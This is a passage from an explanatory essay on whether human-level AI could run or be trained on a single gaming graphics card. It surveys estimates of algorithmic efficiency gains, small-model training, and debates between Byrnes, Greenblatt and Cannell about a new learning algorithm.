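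Despite DeepSeek's experiment, a small model may not always need a teacher. Alibaba soon released QwQ-32B, which it trained mainly by reinforcement learning. QwQ scored 59% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below DeepSeek's distilled model, but scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index, 48 to 41. A student can also surpass its teacher. Microsoft trained Phi 4 largely on artificial text, much of it written by GPT-4-class models, and reported that it beat GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions.

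Many good small models depend on larger ones. Meta's Muse Glimmer runs on a single card but is based on the closed model Spark 1.2, according to Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*. Makers of large models also build on existing ones. Thinking Machines trained its first large model partly on text from open models, including Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

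Another method, called mixture of experts, uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for example, uses 3 billion of its 30 billion. This makes a model faster and cheaper to train but doesn't make it smaller, because a home computer still has to keep every parameter available in case it's needed for the next token. Epoch notes that such models do better than ordinary ones with the same number of active parameters, but worse than ordinary ones with the same total. In 2025, a Qwen3 model that used 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, while one that used all of its 32 billion scored 67%. Developers can train a mixture of experts without a larger model for it to learn from.

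### Tiny models that learn from a few puzzles

Some researchers have trained much smaller networks without text or a larger teacher model. They tested these networks on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, sets of visual puzzles from the makers of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

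Guan Wang and colleagues introduced a network with 27 million parameters in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). It has two parts that run repeatedly, one updating quickly and the other slowly, which the researchers compared to the different speeds of activity in the brain. An outer loop feeds the network's result back in to improve its answer. They trained it on about 1,000 puzzles and many altered copies, such as ones with the colours swapped. It solved 40% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 5% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

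ARC Prize repeated the test on puzzles it keeps private, and the scores fell to 32% and 2%. It then changed one part of the system at a time to see how much each contributed. The brain-like structure contributed little, because an ordinary network of the same size came within about five percentage points of the two-speed design. The outer loop mattered much more, because a single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points.

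The choice of training puzzles mattered even more. The network had trained on the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not on the answers to the puzzles themselves. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31% on the public test, compared with 41% after the full training. Most of its ability therefore came from learning the particular puzzles it would have to solve. Unlike a person, who can work from the examples straight away, it needed more training before it could attempt a new puzzle.

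In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the idea with her Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces the two parts with one smaller, two-layer network of 7 million parameters. She reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize measured 40% and 6% on its private puzzles. An early version of OpenAI's o3 had already scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, but it used far more computation.

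Training the tiny model took four H100s about three days. An RTX 5090 would need about two months at the same fraction of its peak speed, so a patient hobbyist could do it. The result supports part of the claim that a human-level AI could run on a home computer, because it shows that a small network can solve some reasoning problems by running many times. But the model can only do the puzzles it was trained on. It can't read an instruction or use what it learned from one kind of problem to start on a very different one.

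### What one card can train

Memory used to be the main obstacle to training an LLM at home. With ordinary methods, an RTX 5090 has enough memory to train a model of only about 2 billion parameters. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes a program that trains models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single RTX 4090. The program moves much of the data to the PC's main memory, uses 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic, and recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them. It can also train a 7-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB card if the PC has more than 54 GB of main memory.

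That leaves time as the main limit. On an RTX 4090, the program trains a 7-billion-parameter model at 4,300 tokens a second, which is 61% of what the card could do in theory. At that speed, the training time depends on how much text the model reads:

| Text for a 7-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Words a child hears by age 12 | 130 million | 8 hours |
| Chinchilla's rule of thumb | 140 billion | 1 year |
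| Training text of Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 110 years |

A home computer can fine-tune a model, since this often needs no more text than the table's first row. It can also train small models of limited ability. For example, an RTX 5090 would take about a week to train Karpathy's $100 chatbot. Training a good general model would take far longer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the most intelligent model for a consumer card in August 2025, according to an Artificial Analysis post that Willison (2025) quoted. Epoch estimates that training it took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An RTX 5090 running at its peak 16-bit rate would need 83 years to do that much computation.

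The success of home models is therefore good evidence that a model with a lot of ability can run on one graphics card after someone else has paid for the training, but weak evidence for a compact learner of the kind Byrnes expects. Qwen3.8 27B and its rivals came from ordinary large-scale training, and distillation passes on what a larger model has learned without showing how to learn it with little compute.

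But the table also shows how much would change if somebody found such a learner. An RTX 4090 can already train a 7-billion-parameter network overnight on as many words as a child encounters growing up. Today's methods would produce only a poor model. A better learning algorithm could use a thousand times more computation on each word and still finish in about a year.

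## How fast is the computation needed for a given ability falling?

Each year, developers need less computation to train an AI to a given level of ability, even without the new kind of learner that Byrnes expects. If this went on long enough, ordinary improvements could make it possible to train a human-level AI on a home computer. Published estimates of how fast the required computation falls range from a factor of about 1.6 to a factor of 60 per year, partly because they measure different things.

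### Fixing the level of performance

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and comparing how much training compute different models needed to reach it. If one model took 10²⁴ FLOP and another took 10²³ a year later, the requirement fell tenfold in that year. Faster chips don't change this count, since a FLOP is the same operation on any chip. Better training data lowers it, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead.

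Researchers also express the same gain the other way round:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

With a tenfold gain, a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP performs as well as an older design would have on 10²⁵.

The first well-known measurement concerned image recognition. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compared AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified photographs far better than earlier programs, with later networks that matched its performance. By 2019, the best of them needed 44 times less training compute. The requirement had halved every 16 months, falling by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Some of the gain came from going through the photographs fewer times, and the rest from doing less arithmetic on each one. The gain was also larger because AlexNet had been trained for longer than necessary. If its makers had stopped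 after 62 passes through the photographs, the gain would have been 30-fold. A later estimate for image recognition, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), has the requirement halving every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

### From 3 to 60 times a year

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law that included each model's release date as well as its size and data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year. They also found that growth in computation had improved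 the models more than better algorithms had.

Anson Ho has since criticised his own method in Epoch AI's essay. The method assumed that every laboratory had equally good techniques at any given date, which is plainly false. He reports another researcher's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The method also covered only the first stage of an LLM's training.

Text prediction is a narrow measure, and most tests of broader ability become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Their formula for a model's score on a test is

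score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is a curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Since many models took several of the same tests, the researchers could compare an early model with a recent one even if the two had no test in common.

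They then related ability to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability increases with extra computation, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating *k* requires models of different sizes that share one training recipe. Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and their average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

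That figure is very uncertain. The estimate is 5 times a year from the first Llama family, 4 from the second and 20 from Llama 3.1, and the researchers don't know why the last is so much higher. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Aaron Scher set thresholds five points apart on the Artificial Analysis index. For each threshold, heracked the models from 2023 to 2025 that passed it with less training compute than any before, and drew a line through them. In the median line, the training compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average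 weighted by his own judgment of each line's reliability gives a factor of about 60 a year.

The rate varies greatly between score thresholds. At 20 points, just below GPT-4's score, the computation required fell by a factor of 8.6 a year. At 40 points it fell by a factor of 16.5 a year, and at 45 points by about 30,000. At 50 points it fell by a factor of only 2 a year, but that estimate is based on two models released five weeks apart. Leaving out only the 45-point threshold would reduce Scher's weighted average from about 60 to 25.

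A commenter argued that the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered, and suspected that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figure. Scher removed both and still got a weighted average of 44, with the median unchanged. The commenter accepted this but still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Scher's best guess was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

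Scher and the commenter then predicted how much less compute would be needed in September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. Scher expected a twentyfold drop and the commenter about a thirteenfold one, so they disagreed more about the method than about the forecast. Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, so new scores can't be used to test the predictions directly.

### Why catching up is faster

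Scher measured how quickly other developers can reach a level that one developer has already reached. The first two estimates try to measure something closer to how much improved algorithms help the leading developers advance.

Catching up is easier for several reasons. Later developers know that the goal is achievable and often know roughly how the first group did it. They can also train on the output of the first model, and the usual count leaves out the computation that went into that model. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training computation. The first model to reach a level may also have used more computation than it needed. Grok 3 was the first in Scher's data to pass 45 points, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the computation, a drop too large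 to come from one week's improvement in algorithms.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found the same contrast in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of training compute, improvements shared across the field, each company's own methods, and differences between individual models. Shared improvements reduced the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, by a factor of 7.5 in nearly two years, or roughly 3 per year. But the leading models' training compute grew by a factor of almost 5,000 over the same period and accounts for 80 to 90% of their performance.

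For small models, by contrast, the least compute any major developer used to reach a score of 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold, from about 10²³ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²¹. At its peak 16-bit rate, an RTX 5090 would have needed about 19 years for the first of these training runs and less than five months for the last. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. A score of 15% is low, though, and some of those small developers may have used larger models to help develop theirs.

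The rate of catching up matters more for running a human-level AI on a home computer, as long as someone else builds one first. It would do little to help a hobbyist who wanted to be first.

### Gains that appear only in large training runs

All these estimates infer progress from models that companies happened to release. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the earlier estimate of 3 times a year implies.

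The researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, and changed one component at a time. They tested different activation functions (which determine how each artificial neuron responds to its input), ways of recording word order, ways of keeping signals within a stable range, schedules for the size of each learning step, and procedures for adjusting parameters. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than half, and changing the schedule made almost no difference. Going from an older type of network to a modern Transformer with all the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings together.

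The researchers could not easily test some other inventions, so they used published estimates: about 2 times for mixture of experts, up to 3 for better data, and 1.7 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Even with these, the total for small training runs was less than 100 times, far short of 22,000.

Most of the missing gain showed up in comparisons between networks of different sizes. Before 2017, the best language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. A Transformer can look back at any earlier word directly. At a fairly easy level of text prediction, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a harder level it needed 29 times less. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run. But a modern Transformer and one with parts from 2017 improved with scale at nearly the same rate, so the smaller inventions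 saved about the same proportion of compute at any size.

A second gain that grows with scale came from Chinchilla's rule for balancing parameters and text. OpenAI's earlier rule had led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they read. The mistake cost little in small runs but more and more in large ones. Extending both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues calculated

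total gain = 352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

That is about 2.1 times a year since 2012. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimated total gain is about 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

Much of the measured progress therefore came from spending more on training, without any new ideas. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then changed only the size of their models, their algorithms would seem to improve every year when compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. They would show no improvement when compared with other Transformers.

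The result relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM training runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the budgets the result is supposed to explain. Better settings for the large LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI has estimated that this training improves models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

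A home computer could still benefit from nearly all the gains up to 2023. An RTX 5090 can do 10¹⁶ FLOP in under a minute, and in a year at its peak 16-bit rate it could do 6.6 × 10²¹, half of the 2023 budget. But if developers design and test newer inventions in runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, some may save much less computation in a run that fits on one card. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes an earlier review and set of small tests, which also found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computation to develop and confirm.

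This bias may partly reflect where companies have put their effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers who could not increase their computation might find algorithms that make better and better use of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

### Better text

Some of the remaining progress comes from better training data. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of this progress, though he sees signs that new network designs and training procedures have begun to contribute more. Companies once trained models on almost unfiltered web pages. Now they select text carefully, pay experts to write some of it, and generate more with other models.

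In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 about 13 hours at its peak rate, six years of better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. When they measured both together, the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.57 a year.

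This is the lowest of the yearly rates and the closest to what a person could observe at home. It may still be too low in general, because Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and did not study text written by experts or by other models. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, since a large model has enough capacity to learn from good and bad text alike. If so, better data favours the home computer, unlike the inventions that help only at scale. But the collections they tested were mostly selections from the same archive of the web, and filtering that archive can improve the data only so much.

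Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also thinks that learning algorithms have improved slowly. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer itself and its proper settings, better algorithms have improved computational efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He rejects a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, because he thinks it probably counts some gains twice. For example, engineers may work hard to keep a larger cluster of chips as busy as a smaller one. If they count this work as algorithmic progress and also count the extra chips as more computation, they count the same gain twice. Byrnes adds that such engineering has a limit, because no chip can be more than 100% busy.

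Byrnes checked his account against Karpathy's nanochat. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and Karpathy can now train a higher-scoring model for about $73 (Willison, 2026). The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. Byrnes suggests that a factor of 6 came from hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from adapting the program to the chips, and 8 from better training text. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

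His case for the home computer therefore doesn't rest on the trend. If learning algorithms for LLMs improve by only 30% a year, it will take decades to shrink a training run of today's size enough to fit on a gaming PC, unless better data or a different method provides most of the reduction.

### Ability per parameter

The number of parameters needed for a given ability is falling as well. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this with "capability density":

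density = parameters a reference model would need for the same scores / parameters the model has

A model with 10 billion parameters that performs as well as a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a 12-fold increase per year. The exact rate depends on the choice of tests and reference model.

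At that rate, a model with 40 billion parameters, about the most that an RTX 5090 can run in practice, would match one with 753 billion after 14 months. This is slightly longer than the lag of several months to a year between home models and the frontier. But density is a poor guide to how much computation training takes.

The densing law also doesn't apply to everything a model learns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the law held for facts, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The actual gain was less than 2 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero, though larger models did score higher. Small models have apparently become much better at reasoning without storing more facts. This suits Karpathy's plan for a small core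 that looks things up, but it is a problem for any AI that has to store a lot of knowledge in the model itself.

### A race to train GPT-2

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how quickly a small training run can improve when many people work on it. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on web text as fast as possible, using eight H100s. The target is the accuracy of Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. The main limit on entries is that a model can use at most about 124 million parameters for each token (Gundlach, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*).

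*modded-nanogpt*, the contest's public record, begins with Karpathy's time of 45 minutes in May 2024. By January 2025 the record was 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. It stayed near 3 minutes until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. An RTX 5090 running at the same fraction of its peak speed would take about an hour and a half to do the same run. *NanoGPT Speedrun*, an undated summary written by an AI, gives a later record of under 90 seconds.

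The first eight months brought a 15-fold gain, and the next nine or so brought less than a third more. This fits with contestants finding the easy savings first. AI programs now look for savings too, with modest results so far. In two weeks of May 2026, two coding agents made about 10,000 attempts at a version of the contest that counts training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the better agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

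The main contest measures time on one type of machine, so a program that uses the chips more fully does better even if it does no less arithmetic. As Gundlach notes, the contest can't show gains that appear only at larger scale, and contestants can tune their entries to the target in ways that may not help elsewhere. A 15-fold gain in eight months is therefore poor evidence of how fast the computation needed is falling for LLMs in general.

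### From a data centre to a graphics card

These rates give very different answers to how long it would take for a frontier model's training to shrink to the scale of a human lifetime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so suppose a leading model took 5 × 10²⁶. Byrnes's estimate of the brain's computation gives about 6 × 10²² FLOP for the first twenty years of life, which is 8,300 times less. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, then

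years = log(5 × 10²⁶ / 6 × 10²²) / log *r*

Even 6 × 10²² FLOP would take an RTX 5090 nine years at its peak 16-bit rate. The last column of the table therefore shows how long it would be before the card could finish in one year.

| Fall per year | Source of the rate | Years to reach 6 × 10²² FLOP | Years until an RTX 5090 could do it in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han, small training runs | 20 | 25 |
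| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 2023 budgets | 12 | 15 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, text prediction | 8 | 10 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, many tests on one scale | 5 | 6 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess in 2026 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 3 | 4 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 2 | 3 |

Ho gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year for his best guess, so the times in the third column could be anywhere from 2 to 13 years. He finds even his own figure hard to explain, because at 10 times a year, DeepSeek's V3 model would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier, although the two designs are fairly similar.

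The faster rates would also undermine rules based on training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold reductions a year in the compute needed for a given ability, warns that governments would have to keep lowering the compute threshold at which they monitor training.

These numbers hold only if the rate stays the same while the requirement falls 8,300-fold, so they are not forecasts. The higher rates come from only two or three years of data. Inventions that work best at large scale may also stop helping as the training run shrinks.

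There may also be a limit to how far the computation can fall. With 6 × 10²² FLOP, a developer could train a 64-billion-parameter model, the largest that fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, on only about 160 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of the text that Meta used for Llama 3.1. If storing facts continues to take as many parameters and as much repetition as it does now, a model trained on so little text would store far fewer facts, however good its reasoning.

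The calculation also assumes a level of ability that an existing model has already reached. The wait for a human-level AI on a home computer would start only when somebody trained the first human-level AI, which might take much more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training that took a hundred times more would lengthen the wait by about four years if the computation needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, or by about one year if it fell by a factor of 60.

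## Could a new learning algorithm bring the saving all at once?

Byrnes expects human-level AI to reach the home computer through the discovery of a different learning algorithm rather than through gradual improvements in LLMs. He expects this algorithm to be so efficient that the rates of improvement measured for LLMs would not apply to it. In 2025 he guessed that the discovery would take 5 to 25 years, though he admitted that nobody knows.

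### The case for an undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes thinks intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that LLMs lack, and that developers make up for the lack with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. For example, a person who wants to run a restaurant works out how, but he expects that developers who want an LLM to run one would collect records from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. His bar for human-level ability here is again an AI that could build a billion-dollar company without human help.

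Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, which he describes as about 100 million copies of a small unit with roughly six layers. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into a program that learns language, science and business as people do, but the simulations built so far are toy models. He concludes that there is a powerful learning algorithm no one has found yet.

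The brain proves that some algorithm can reach human ability with no more energy and experience than a brain uses, but not that this algorithm differs in kind from those in use. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that brains are so strange that researchers might not recognise a familiar algorithm inside one. The cortex also doesn't show that the algorithm would fit on one graphics card. Byrnes bases that claim on his estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure.

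### Each method has its own curve

Byrnes argues that the curves relating computation to performance in LLMs are irrelevant to a new method, because different methods follow different curves. For language models, such a curve often has the form

*L* − *E* = *a* / *C*^η

where *L* is the loss, *E* is the part of it that training can't remove, and *C* is the training compute. A better method can have a lower *a*, which saves the same proportion of computation in every training run. Or it can have a higher η, which saves more as the runs get larger.

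Byrnes's example comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same text. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later words. However, the graph Byrnes cites compares models with equal numbers of parameters, not equal training compute.

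Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2017 training budgets, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach the same performance. A new method can therefore save a lot of compute in a short time.

But the switch from LSTMs to Transformers is more relevant to data centres than to home computers. The Transformer had a higher η, so its advantage was smallest in small training runs. Byrnes needs a method that reaches human ability in a training run about a thousand times smaller than GPT-4's, and the switch is not an example of that.

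### Why has nobody found it?

Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, so one might expect them to have found a much better algorithm if it existed. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but he offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and perhaps nuclear chain reactions. He also points out that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. The proof may still turn out to be short, since many proofs look simple once somebody has found them.

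Another of his readers gave a better reason why the discovery might come now. Researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments that use as much computation as a human lifetime, roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. He estimated that this much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. He thought this and similar reasons could not by themselves justify putting the probability of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%.

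Jacob Cannell doubts there is much left to find. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that evolution explored designs for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in distantly related animals. AI researchers then arrived at the same solution, which he describes as neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference. He compares this to video games, where programmers soon got nearly everything they could out of each new machine, and no engineer could run a modern game engine on a graphics card from 2000.

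Cannell expects training a human-level AI to take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the lower figure would take an RTX 5090 about 150 years at its peak 16-bit rate. His argument is strongest against the idea of an algorithm far more efficient than the brain. Byrnes's argument mostly requires one as efficient as the brain, so their dispute depends on how much computation a brain does and how well a graphics card can do the same work.

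### Rivals of the Transformer

Researchers have already tried many alternatives to the Transformer. *The End of Transformers* (2025) sorts the main ones into modified forms of the Transformer's attention mechanism, recurrent networks, state-space models (which carry a compressed summary of the text forward) and hybrids. Several perform about as well as a Transformer, but none performs much better. One of Byrnes's readers took this to mean that they all face the same limit, and that most progress comes from scale.

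Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison, in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. xLSTM is a modern descendant of the LSTM, the network that the Transformer replaced. They trained 672 xLSTM and Transformer models, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using the same text and training procedure for both designs. At every budget they tested, xLSTM predicted text better than a Transformer trained with equal compute. However, they developed xLSTM themselves. Their Transformer also followed the design of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, and a newer one might have done better.

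xLSTM does roughly the same learning as a Transformer with less computation. A Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the text's length. xLSTM's computation grows only in proportion to the length, so the best xLSTM for a given compute budget can have more parameters. But when Beck and colleagues compared the best models at each budget, a model's size predicted its performance in much the same way for both designs, and both needed similar amounts of text.

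Another reader replied that these networks might share a limit because they share an approach. They all learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, and their makers adjust the parameters in much the same way. The networks' similar results suggest that rearranging the network won't bring a thousandfold saving, but they give little evidence about a program that learns in some other way.

### Would weaker versions come first?

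Paul Christiano argued in "Takeoff speeds" (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already be changing the world. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. When he and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that earlier versions would exist but doubted that they would be useful. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced hardly any power. Similarly, the Wright brothers' early prototypes were not working aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than the one that succeeded.

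Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applied Christiano's argument to Byrnes's new algorithm. He expects its first version to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computation as a brain does in a human lifetime. By Byrnes's estimate of the brain's computation, that would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or three times what was used to train GPT-4. A large company could afford that, but no hobbyist could. Greenblatt thinks developers would combine the early version with LLMs and improve it step by step. He expects somebody to use a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

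He also argues that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, which took many years of research. Another reader added that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that were each useful on their own. If there were 20 of them, researchers might find a few and then spend years on the rest.

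Byrnes answers that an incomplete version of the new algorithm would do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so few people would pay attention to it. By the time it did something impressive, most of the work would be done. He guesses that the remaining steps to superintelligence, meaning an AI much better and faster than people at nearly everything, would take up to 30 person-years of research, spread over no more than two years. The parts that researchers copy first may also be useless without the later ones, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece might not move until the last piece was in place.

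That reply explains why the world might get little warning, but it doesn't show that the first working version would take little compute to train. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that people working on a given method quickly get close to the best efficiency it allows, and he cites the history of LLMs in support. He calls that history weak evidence and says he did not check the record in image recognition, where efficiency rose 44-fold over seven years. The two sides are closer on home computers than they seem, because Greenblatt's gradual progress could still lead to a human-level AI that runs on a gaming card, and Byrnes's probability of running one on such a card already allows for three years of improvement.

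### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched history for sudden technological progress. In a 2020 update, it reported ten events that each advanced some measure by more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. It also found 53 smaller or less certain jumps. Large jumps do happen, but the researchers looked where jumps seemed likely, so the count doesn't give the odds of a jump in a technology picked at random.

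Several of the ten came from building something unusually big, such as the steamship *Great Eastern* or the George Washington Bridge. Two look more like the discovery Byrnes expects. In 1987 a new class of ceramics allowed superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance, at far higher temperatures than before. The first nuclear weapons increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by an amount that would have taken up to several thousand years at the earlier rate of progress. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in how much explosive power a dollar could buy. A new principle can greatly improve one measure without lowering cost at first, which is what Greenblatt expects from a new learning algorithm.

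### Do better algorithms need large experiments?

The Transformer's history suggests that a small group could find and test a new algorithm without a data centre. Its inventors trained the larger model in their 2017 paper on eight GPUs in three and a half days, using what they estimated was 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An RTX 5090 could do that much arithmetic in about 30 hours at its peak 16-bit rate. AlexNet was also trained on just two gaming cards in 2012.

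Showing that a design still works at large scale takes much more computation. The 672 models that Beck and colleagues trained took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in total, which would take an RTX 5090 about 48 years. DeepSeek found large savings with limited hardware, but its most important innovations work best at large scale. According to Epoch AI, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 31 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

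Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to avoid this difficulty. If a complete training run needs very little computation, researchers can test and revise ideas much faster than they can with LLMs. This argument assumes that the algorithm needs as little computation as he thinks, so it isn't evidence that it does. If early versions are 1,000 times less efficient, as Greenblatt suggests, small groups could test parts of the algorithm but could not complete a full run.

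Many past improvements worked best at scale, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks these improvements could support arguments for or against a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips.

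### How much room is left?

Even a perfect learning algorithm would need some computation, so the saving has a limit. In "How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought guessed that, once AI had taken over AI research, software could still become between a million and 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) times more efficient. The range is wide because nobody knows how far the brain is from the best possible learner.

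A saving of about 8,300 times would bring a frontier training run down to Byrnes's estimate for a human lifetime. If Davidson and Houlden are roughly right, software limits would not prevent that. But their range is a judgment used as an input to a model, and room for improvement doesn't mean that one discovery would provide the whole saving. Cannell thinks the brain is already close to the best achievable trade-offs, and so would expect much less room for improvement beyond the brain's own efficiency.

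### Will LLMs get there first?

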